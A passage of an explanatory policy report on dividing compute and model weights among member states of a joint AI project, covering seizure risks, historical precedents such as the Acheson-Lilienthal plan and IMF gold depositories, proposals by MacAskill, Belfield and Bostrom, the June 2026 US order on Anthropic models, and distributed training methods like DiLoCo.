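# Split custody of joint AI projects: dividing compute and model weights among member states

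## What would a joint AI project have to divide so that no host state could take it?

Split custody is an arrangement in which states that build an advanced AI system together also divide control of it, so that no member can take the whole system. This is difficult largely because building and using such a system takes a great many specialised chips, which sit in data centres, and every data centre is on some state's territory. If the members quarrelled, or if the system proved far more valuable than expected, the host state could use its police, courts and army to seize the site, and the other members would have only a treaty to protect their share. The American Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 addressed a similar worry about atomic plants. Split custody of AI has so far only been proposed.

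States consider joint projects because few of them could build a leading model alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Other states can adopt American or Chinese systems, knowing the supplier may cut off service or withhold the best capabilities, or they can hold off and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to pool their resources instead. But the pooled chips have to be located in some country, and the other members may come to depend on that host instead of the United States.

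### What there is to take

Today's AI models are stored as very long lists of numbers called weights. During training, chips run the model on vast quantities of data, compute how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, but not the intermediate results that chips produce while answering a question or the databases in which a chatbot looks things up. A host state that took the weights could replace most of the rest, but the databases and surrounding software alone would not give it a working model.

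The project's compute consists of its chips and the data centres that house them. Training the model and running it compete for this compute. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that training recently took up nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity, and forecasts that the load will shift towards running models over the next five to ten years. The members will therefore need chips they can trust for as long as they use the model, not only during training.

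A state needs both weights and compute to use the capability, but weights are easier to steal because, unlike a data centre, they can be carried over a border. *CloakLM* (2026) describes weights as holding months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing in a compact form that is ready to run. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the other members may not notice.

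The project's own chips matter less if the host has many others. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, count roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip) operating in the United States at the start of 2026, against about 123,000 in Europe. If the American government obtained the weights, it would have plenty of other machines to run them on. A small host might have almost none outside the project, so it could do much less with copied weights unless it also controlled the project's site.

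That second barrier is getting lower. According to Stanford figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Part of that drop comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones, so the cost of running a particular stolen model falls more slowly. Hardware costs alone fell about 30% a year.

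Weights exist in three conditions, and an intruder would find something different in each.

Stored weights are not in use, so their keepers can encrypt them, and a thief without the key gets only unreadable data. The keepers then have to guard the key instead of the file, and the key is much smaller and much easier to divide.

During training, the chips constantly read and rewrite the weights, and engineers save regular snapshots so they can recover from a crash. A host that seized the site halfway through would get an unfinished model and, more usefully, the machines to finish it. *CloakLM* notes that training tends to take place on uniform, purpose-built clusters that their operators control tightly. This helps against outside thieves but offers little protection if the operator answers to the host.

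Weights are most exposed while in use, because ordinary chips need them in readable form. The same file also serves millions of requests, often on rented chips in shared buildings across several regions, which is why *CloakLM* treats running a model as a high-risk phase. A project could reduce the exposure by keeping the weights in very few places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests the data centre where the model was trained and perhaps a few others, mainly so that inspectors could monitor every use. For this to work, another party must be able to verify that the site is secure against its own insiders, and in a joint project the most capable insider may be the host state. The paper warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

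### What the host can do

The host state can send officers into the site. It can order staff, by law or by threat, to hand over passwords or keep the machines running, and its own citizens among them will find it hard to refuse. It can cut the fibre links so that the other members can no longer monitor the site or send it commands. It can copy any readable weights. It can also shut the other members out without moving any machines, which takes no technical skill.

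A state can have power over a data centre through the company that operates it, as well as through territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to see how often the operator's nationality could bring a site under foreign legal authority. It concludes that building a data centre locally does not guarantee control if a foreign company runs it. Spreading a joint project's sites over five countries therefore achieves less than it seems to if one member's companies operate all five.

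### The order of June 2026

Would-be members of a joint project have a recent example of exclusion. Project Glasswing, run by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gives selected organisations its strongest model for finding and fixing software flaws. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened the programme to European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

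Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. It complied the same day but said publicly that it disagreed with the order.

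The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends private notices of this type, mostly about chip sales to China, and that this one was new in its breadth. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, and it counted remote use over the internet as an export. Three advisory opinions from the department's own export-control bureau, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, had indicated that such use was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

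American organisations regained access first. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts over 100 American companies and federal agencies in the first group to return. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was then available only to US organisations with government approval. ENISA obtained Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

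The episode reveals little about whether a government would break its word to partners who had paid for a model. Nobody seized anything, Mythos belonged to a private company, and the Europeans had no treaty and no stake in it. The stated concern was a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that method let users do nothing that weaker models could not do. The episode is much better evidence of how a host could exclude its partners. One letter, on contested legal grounds, was enough to cut off foreign users within hours, and under the same wording a host could have sent the other members' engineers home from their own project. A government may not even need a letter. ABC News also reports that on 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its newest model to a small group of approved customers at the administration's request.

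Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that a foreign government can revoke Europe's access to its strongest cyber tool at its discretion, and they argue for a multinational project as the remedy. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, calls European scepticism about relying on the United States a legitimate response to an accumulated imbalance.

### Equal copies or a joint lock

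A project can try to make seizure pointless in two ways, and proposals tend to run them together.

In an equal-copy design with five member states, each state holds a full copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. If the host state seizes the main site, it gains the building and the machines there, but no capability that the others lack. The allied partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close to this design. One of its options is to transfer the trained weights securely to licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country, which could then adapt the model and offer it to users at home. If ENISA had held Mythos 5 on those terms, with its own chips, the June letter could not have switched the model off there.

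However, equal copies of the weights do not give members equal power, because a member with ten times the chips can run the same model on ten times as many tasks. The copies also don't include the next model, which may be half-trained at the site the host has seized. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, and any holder can adapt its copy and remove the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes this last danger for models whose weights anyone may download.

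In a joint-lock design, no member can use the weights unless enough of the five agree, say three. A host that seized the main site would find an encrypted file. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a design of this type, in which two-thirds of the founding members would have to consent before anyone could decrypt the weights. Such a design risks deadlock, because if three of the five refuse, or cannot agree among themselves, nobody can use a model that all five paid for. The lock also protects the weights only until the members open it. The weights are then loaded into the memory of chips on some host's territory, and unless the project has some further protection for running them, that host has a readable copy within reach.

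The choice between equal copies and a joint lock depends on what the members fear. If they fear exclusion, as the Europeans had reason to in June 2026, equal copies address that directly, and a joint lock may even hurt them by giving the others a veto. If they fear that one state will use the system to dominate the rest, which is MacAskill's main concern, equal copies do not prevent it, because that state can act alone with its own copy. A single model cannot use both designs, because equal copies give every member a full copy, while a joint lock leaves no copy that any member can read. A project could, however, hand out copies of last year's model while keeping the newest one locked.

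Designers have four tools. First, they can put the project's sites in several countries, so that no host has all the compute. In an equal-copy design each site could carry on alone, whereas in a joint-lock design each would hold only a piece. Second, they can lock the weights in storage and, if possible, while chips are training or running the model. This suits only a joint-lock design, because a member that needs the others' consent to open its copy does not have an independent copy. Third, they can give the other members a way to disable a site, either remotely or by prior arrangement. This makes the chips less valuable to a host that seizes them, but it does not affect weights the host has already copied. Fourth, they can staff every site with people from several member states, who would see a seizure begin and could refuse to help with it. However, these staff would also learn how the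 system works, and any of them could take that knowledge, or a drive of copied files, home to another government.

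## Who has proposed dividing such a project between countries, and on what terms?

The oldest detailed plan for spreading a dangerous technology across host countries concerns atomic energy. In March 1946, five American consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Nations and companies would keep the safer work, such as running power reactors on fuel that is hard to turn into a bomb.

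An international owner has to put its plants in some country. In 1946 Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, and the consultants admitted that other nations could find security only in trusting American intentions or in running secret atomic programmes of their own. They wanted the Authority's charter to specify where its plants and stockpiles would go, to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. The balance was meant to hold even if the United Nations collapsed or one government suddenly seized all the plants and stockpiles on its soil.

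Their argument has four steps.

1. Guards cannot protect a plant from the country around it. A United Nations force might be desirable, but it would be little more than a token.
2. The protection lies in the plants elsewhere. If one nation seizes the plants on its territory, the others have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure need not put them at a disadvantage.
3. Seizure is an alarm that nobody can miss. The consultants gave great weight to danger signals that the public would find simple and vivid.
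4. The alarm comes early. After a seizure, a year or more would pass before the seizer had enough weapons to influence a war.

The year's delay depended on engineering. The consultants wanted small stockpiles, kept as far as possible in forms unsuitable for bombs, and plants designed to be as harmless as their purpose allowed. They also put security ahead of economics when choosing which countries would get the dangerous plants. Each chosen country could choose the site within its borders and would receive the electricity.

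The Authority would recruit its staff internationally and give much weight to nationality. The consultants reasoned that an organisation that did research would attract better people than a pure police force, and that a mixed staff would help governments feel closely connected to the Authority. They did not suggest that foreign engineers inside a plant would deter its host from seizing it.

### Which steps hold for a trained model

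The point about guards carries over unchanged. A few foreign guards at a data centre could not stop the host's army either.

The 1946 plan's balance between plants carries over only in part to a joint AI project. The equal-copy design comes closest to it, because a host gains no advantage by seizing one site. But under the 1946 plan no nation could legally own a bomb-making plant, so only the Authority's sites needed balancing. A joint AI project would exist alongside thousands of private and national data centres. Five equal project sites would not balance power among their hosts if one host also had most of the world's other chips. The argument works better among members of similar size, such as a group of European states.

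Soldiers at the gates of a data centre would be as clear a warning as soldiers at Oak Ridge. Theft of the weights would give no such warning, because an insider can copy them without removing anything from the inventory, whereas stolen uranium would be missed. A host could also use its ordinary law instead of soldiers, and members of a joint project might then spend weeks disputing whether an order like the American one of June 2026 was a seizure.

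The year's delay is the step that fails most completely. A host that seizes a site where a finished model is running already has the weights loaded on working chips and could use them the same day. It can also copy them onto every other suitable chip it owns, whereas a government that seized reactors would have had to produce bomb material gradually.

Encryption can restore some of the delay. If the host finds only encrypted weights, it gains the machines but must still train a model on them, which takes weeks or months. It faces a similar delay if it seizes the site early in a training run. Encryption therefore does roughly what the consultants wanted from diluted uranium. But the delay is still shorter than a year, and it helps the other members only if they have sites of their own to use in that time.

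### Why the plan failed

The United States never put forward the consultants' plan as written. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the country at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented his own version in June 1946, adding punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones would come first and a system of control would follow.

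The Soviet government objected to giving up its veto and to letting a body in which it expected a Western majority own and inspect its industry. It also objected to the Americans keeping their bombs while everyone else opened their territory. In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

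The consultants had foreseen part of this. In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes a handover in stages, with American knowledge and plants passing to the Authority over a period of years. The consultants reassured American readers that the United States would have such plants on its own soil throughout, and so would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. The Soviet government saw the same arrangement as years of vulnerability under an American monopoly. The consultants wrote that the order of the steps would not affect whether the finished system worked, but might decide whether nations accepted it.

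A joint AI project that included the United States would have the same difficulty at the start. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, so it would have to wait for, or pay for, equivalent sites abroad, and its partners would be exposed until those sites opened. Allies may tolerate this better than Cold War rivals did. The failure of 1946 is otherwise weak evidence about dividing sites, since nobody ever tested the strategic balance, Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and Stalin may not have accepted any version of the plan.

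### The Fund's gold

The International Monetary Fund, founded in the same years, did spread a joint asset among its members: the gold it collected from them. Manly's *The IMF's Gold Depositories* quotes the rule, Article XIII, Section 2(b) of the Fund's Articles of Agreement. At least half of the gold was initially to go to a depository in the country of the Fund's principal office, the United States, and at least 40% to depositories that the other four largest members chose. In an emergency, the Fund's board could move all of it anywhere safe.

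The first list of depositories, from September 1946, was New York, London, Shanghai, Paris and Bombay. Early drafts had included Moscow, but the Soviet Union declined to join and India took the fifth place. The depositories were accounts at the hosts' central banks, so the Fund had no vaults of its own. That September a Fund official pointed to civil war in China and political unrest in India as reasons for caution.

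Each member could say where it preferred to deliver its gold. By June 1947 New York held 56.7% of the gold, London 35.3%, Paris 5.9% and Bombay 2.0%. Manly notes that only India's contribution went to Bombay and that nobody sent gold to Shanghai. The *Rules and Regulations of the International Monetary Fund* now provide for depositories in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and India.

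The members thus kept to the percentages but still put 92% of the gold in two cities, because they trusted the hosts and expected to need the gold there. A joint AI project that let members choose their own sites would probably end up just as concentrated, because members would favour places with cheap power and existing data centres.

Dividing by percentage also protects gold better than it protects a model. If the United States had seized the gold in New York, the other members would still have had the remaining 43%, worth as much per ounce as before. Chips are somewhat similar, since those in one country keep working when another country's are lost. Weights are different, because a host with one full copy has the whole model, no matter how many copies are held elsewhere.

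### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill published the fullest plan for AI itself through Forethought in January 2026. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He wants a project in which no single country ends up controlling AGI or the more powerful systems that may follow it.

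Five of the nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan so that China might join later. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

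MacAskill would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. He favors the American half because it makes the project attractive to Washington and because electricity is generally cheaper there. The 1946 consultants had ranked strategic balance above such considerations. MacAskill's plan instead gives the largest share to the member he most wants to restrain, and relies on two technical safeguards to do so.

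MacAskill proposes two safeguards in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. The first is a set of shutdown switches in the data centres, available to the leaders of every founding country. The second, "if technically feasible", is a two-thirds lock on the weights. Each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to open them. He does not say whether a single founder could use the switches alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the whole project, but if all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown.

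Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training frontier models of their own, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would be enough for most decisions, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including what values the model should follow, when to deploy it and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

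The two-thirds rule is weaker than it looks because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. With 52%, the United States would need almost all of the other founders' votes, or some from newer members. But if companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining 77% counted, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The United States would then need to win only the separate count of founders.

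MacAskill appended a plain-English draft treaty to his plan, but the draft leaves out that count and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. It keeps the equal division of compute between the United States and the other countries, but omits the shutdown switches and the lock on the weights. MacAskill describes the plan as a work in progress, so these omissions may be oversights. Under the treaty as drafted, though, the United States could hold half the compute and a majority on ordinary questions, and would face no technical barrier to taking the rest of what it hosts.

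The name comes from Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions required a further 12.5% from other members, so it needed some European support. The members agreed to renegotiate later, and from 1973 the new terms capped the American share at 40%. MacAskill's draft treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

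This is good evidence that the United States will sometimes accept limits on its vote in a strategic technology, and even make further concessions later, but weaker evidence about what happens when a host wants to leave with the asset. The Americans could not run a global satellite network without foreign consent, because it needed ground stations in the countries it served. A state with a complete AI model and enough chips could run the model without anyone's consent. Its partners' bargaining power would have to come from something else, and may be much smaller five years after AGI than before it.

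MacAskill thinks the other founders' bargaining power lies mainly in the chip industry. They could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell them to China. They could also forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. In exchange for accepting limits, the United States would get partners to share the cost, access to foreign talent and first claim on scarce chips.

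A reader of Forethought's post on the discussion forum LessWrong asked why other countries would join a project in which the United States can win most votes by itself. MacAskill answers that they would otherwise have almost no control over AGI. The order of June 2026, which came five months after he published, strengthens that answer. But an American government with 52% of the votes could make many of the same decisions inside the project.

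### MacAskill's doubts and Finnveden's variant

MacAskill calls an international project desirable "tentatively", expects many details of his plan to be wrong, and does not intend to continue this line of work. He worries mainly that the arrangement has few precedents, that a bureaucratic project would make worse decisions, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Since his first draft, he has grown more hesitant about building something so unusual, because he now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress less dramatically than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems behave as intended.

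A footnote on the shutdown switches includes the caveat "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." The US would be hosting half of a vital system that eight foreign leaders could turn off.

The footnote also gives a milder version, which MacAskill credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. No founder would have any power over another's property, which makes the idea easier to accept in Washington.

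It also protects the partners less. If ownership followed the division of sites, the United States would own half the chips. If it then seized everything within its borders, the other eight founders could destroy only their own half, most or all of which would already be out of its reach. The United States would lose access to foreign chips but keep every chip it owned, whereas under the original switches it could lose those too.

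Finnveden's version is stronger if some of the chips on American soil belong to Japan or Germany. The host would then stand to lose chips on its own territory if it attempted a seizure. But the owners would have to destroy machines in another country's buildings, so they would need the same kind of remote switch as before, and that switch would have to work even if the host tried to stop it.

### Plans that spread the sites for other reasons

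Most of the other proposals that mention sites in several countries are trying to solve a different problem. In their blueprint for pooling the resources of middle-sized economies, Abecassis and colleagues propose a semi-distributed project with a few core facilities, deliberately fewer than the number of members. The core sites would bring enough researchers together, and concentrated chips would still perform somewhat better than scattered ones.

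The sites would include the European Union's five planned "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, which is close to the total that RAND counted in Europe at the start of 2026. A country with one would therefore host a large fraction of the members' chips.

The blueprint contains no lock, no switch and no rule about what happens if a host takes its site. Abecassis and colleagues focus on threats from outside the project, and warn against renting compute from non-members because a foreign provider could tamper with the model or cut off access during a political dispute. They add that better hardware security might one day reduce this danger. The same dangers would arise if a member that hosted a core facility fell out with the others. The blueprint relies on common interests and shared governance to prevent this. That may be reasonable for a group of European democracies, but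 it becomes less so as the model becomes more valuable.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield considers a "virtual" cluster spread across several countries but decides against it. He says training would be slower and more expensive, citing a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Information would also be harder to protect, and inspectors would find it harder to confirm that nobody was running a secret training job.

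He therefore puts the clusters in the United States, with American security agencies guarding the buildings, networks and staff. The American government would make the main decisions after informing or consulting the allies. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries received contracts and access in tiers according to what they paid.

Under Belfield's proposal, allies would protect themselves by speaking up beforehand and by leaving if the project went badly. Leaving is a real threat while the project still needs their money, engineers and chip-making machines, but a much weaker one once the clusters are finished, because a departing ally would leave its share of the chips in America. Belfield's own historical example is discouraging, since Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no part in its decisions and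 lost access to the bomb after the war. His option of sending each ally the finished weights would solve much of this problem for models already trained, but not for the next one.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model based on property rather than treaties. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. Special classes of shares would carry extra votes. The companies would use every available legal device to make expropriation slow and expensive, and American leaders would pledge repeatedly not to attempt it.

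Bostrom argues that property law is older and sturdier than any institution governments might invent for AGI. Wide ownership would also give rich and powerful people in many countries, including the United States, a personal reason to defend it. He thinks this could start quickly because large AI companies already have outside investors, whereas a new international organisation might take years or decades to become effective.

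He would also divide the sites between countries where security allows. If the United States broke its promises, other governments could, as a last resort, seize the company's data centres on their own territory. He also mentions a possible mechanism that would let a set number of parties, acting together, disable important hardware remotely. In MacAskill's plan, seizure by host states is a danger rather than a remedy. The consultants of 1946 relied on a similar threat, since their balance assumed that each nation could take over the plants within its borders.

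Shares protect a claim to profits better than they protect use of the model. Bostrom acknowledges that a host government might restrict sales of the best systems for military reasons, and that rivals would probably keep their own projects going as a result. The June 2026 order, for example, would have left a foreign government's shares in Anthropic untouched while barring that government's staff from the models its investment had helped fund.

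## Can one frontier model be trained in several countries, and at what cost?

Belfield's case for keeping the project's clusters in the United States rested partly on a 2022 experiment in which training across distant sites took about twice as long. Engineers have since cut the traffic between sites roughly a hundredfold. In 2026 Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions about as fast as it could have in one place. No laboratory appears to have published such a run for a model as large as the leading ones, so the members of a joint project would have to extrapolate from much smaller tests.

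### Why training usually happens in one place

Most large training runs are data-parallel, meaning that many groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process a different batch of text. Each group uses its batch to compute a list of changes to the weights, called the gradient. The chips then average the gradients from all the groups and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical. A run repeats this step many thousands of times.

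Distance slows training because the sites must average their gradients, and a gradient contains one number for every weight. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds to send it. If a step takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips at two sites joined by that link would then wait 160 seconds, so they would be busy about 6% of the time.

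Slow messages delay training even inside one building, because no copy of the model can start the next step until the last message arrives. Sur (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, reports that these stragglers dominate performance in very large runs. The paper's network, which OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters, spreads each transfer over many paths and steers around broken links. According to Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster*, companies usually put a whole cluster on one site because remote links carry less data than the wiring inside and become congested.

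### Merging every few dozen steps

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method for training one model across several sites that communicate only occasionally. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own portion of the data for a set number of steps, H. The sites then merge their copies and continue training from the merged model.

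The merge works on the changes since the last merge. Suppose a weight stood at 1.00, and after H steps one site has moved it to 1.04 and another to 1.02. The average change is +0.03. In the simplest version the merged weight is

new weight = old weight + η × average change

where η is a step size that the engineers choose. With η = 1 the result is 1.03, which is the plain average of the two copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, meaning that each merge also carries forward some of the direction of earlier merges, and this gives noticeably better models than plain averaging.

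Merging every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but each merge still sends the whole model over the link at once. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out that computing stalls during this transfer and that one failed link can abort the merge. Their method merges the sites' models only approximately, partly by averaging between random pairs of sites, so a missed exchange makes the merge less exact but doesn't stop it. They tested it on models of up to about 1.5 billion weights.

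*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's answer to the same problem.

1. Every site trains its own copy continuously and never waits for the others.
2. The engineers cut the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. At each step the sites send one fragment, so the whole model goes round once every 24 steps.
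3. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, waits until a minimum number of sites have reported. This minimum is the quorum. In most of Google's tests it was a single site, with a short grace period for others to join.
4. The synchroniser works out how far each site has moved the fragment since the last merge. It averages these changes, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text.
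5. It sends the merged fragment back, and each site overwrites its own version while it carries on training.

For the trillion-weight model, a fragment is about 83 gigabytes and takes about 7 seconds to cross the 100-gigabit link. The chips compute their 10-second step during the transfer, so they lose almost no computing time.

| Method (two sites, 10-second steps) | What each site sends | Time on the link | Time the chips are busy |
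|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 2 TB every step | 160 s per step | about 6% |
| DiLoCo, merging every 24 steps | 2 TB every 24 steps | 160 s after 240 s of computing | 60% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24 fragments | 83 GB every step | 7 s per step, in the background | close to 100% |

The margin is smaller than it looks in the table. The same link would fall behind if each step took 5 seconds. Using eight sites instead of two would also raise the traffic per site by three-quarters, because the sites pass their updates round a ring. The members could buy faster links or compress the updates. Google's team found that storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, while using 2 bits raised it by 32%. Using 4 bits would cut the time needed to send the fragment to under 2 seconds.

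The quorum handles machine failures but does not give members a veto. A site that disconnects from the synchroniser still has a full copy of the model and can keep training it alone.

### What Google tested

The quality tests compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary training on versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of openly available models, with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. For Decoupled DiLoCo, eight groups of chips stood in for eight sites. The two methods scored about the same on seven tests of reading and reasoning. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 51.6 against 52.3 for ordinary training with the smallest model, 62.8 against 62.5 with the middle one and 68.0 against 67.8 with the largest. On tests with images, it was slightly behind at every size, by between 0.8 and 2.1 points.

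The team then simulated breakdowns, assuming that each chip fails about once a year. In a cluster of 1.2 million chips, that means a failure about every 26 seconds. In ordinary training, the cluster did useful work 58% of the time, even with software that carries on with the remaining chips. Eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time, because a failure in one group did not interrupt the other seven. A 5-billion-weight model trained under these conditions scored the same on text as one trained without them.

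Google used thousands of chips, not 1.2 million, and imitated the effect of failures by reducing the amount of data in each step. The assumed failure rate is also high. Meta had one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1, or one per chip in nearly six years. At that rate, ordinary training on 1.2 million chips would probably spend 80% to 88% of its time on useful work, and the advantage of decoupling would be much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Douillard, 2026), compares decoupling's 88% with 27%, the figure for ordinary training without the software that works around failed chips, which makes the gap look larger still.

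The simulation's results for 150,000 chips are more relevant to a joint project, since Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. At that scale, 88% of ordinary training time was productive, compared with 96% for training split into four groups and 98% for eight. Splitting such a project over several countries might therefore not reduce reliability, and could improve it slightly.

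Members would also bring different chips. Google mixed two generations of its chips, with the slowest groups running 18% behind the fastest, and added random speed differences of another 10%. With the grace period, the model was as good as one trained with all eight groups waiting for each other. When the synchroniser merged whatever arrived first, with no grace period, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A joint project would therefore have to allow time for its slower sites.

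Only one of these experiments involved real distance. Google trained its 12-billion-weight model on eight groups of chips spread over the American Midwest, South, West and Great Plains, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with eight groups in one data centre. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because anyone planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth. A trillion-weight model would be about eighty times larger, and each fragment of it would take two to six minutes to send over those links. A joint project would therefore need dedicated lines about as fast as the one in the worked example. Connections of 400 gigabits per second are already standard inside data centres.

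### The largest runs so far

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published training run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026. Independent participants trained the model, which has 72.7 billion weights, over the internet. They compressed their updates 146-fold, and their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The model matched Llama-2-70B, a 2023 Meta model with almost the same number of weights. But the run used about 5 × 10²³ operations, while Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 140 times as many.

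The big laboratories have mostly published work on making single clusters larger. The network that Sur describes allows clusters of well over 100,000 chips, and OpenAI and Microsoft used it to train their latest frontier models, with every copy of the model still updating in step. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models. A company's sites normally have one owner and, in the American cases, one government, so these laboratories have had much less reason than a group of states to split a training run across sites.

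Some operators have started to link neighbouring sites. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, a supplier's account of its own product, describes how the American company WhiteFiber made two data centres 83 kilometres apart work as one cluster. Sites that far apart could lie on opposite sides of many European borders. A link of that length adds less than a millisecond to a round trip, but the delay grows with distance, and Lisbon and Helsinki are more than 3,000 kilometres apart. Close neighbours may therefore be able to train in the ordinary way, while members further apart would need something like DiLoCo.

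Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov sketched a longer chain of 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total, and judged it technically feasible. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports on the first stage of training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights on shared public computers in the EU, which engineers had thought impractical. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each word.

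### Four sites in three countries

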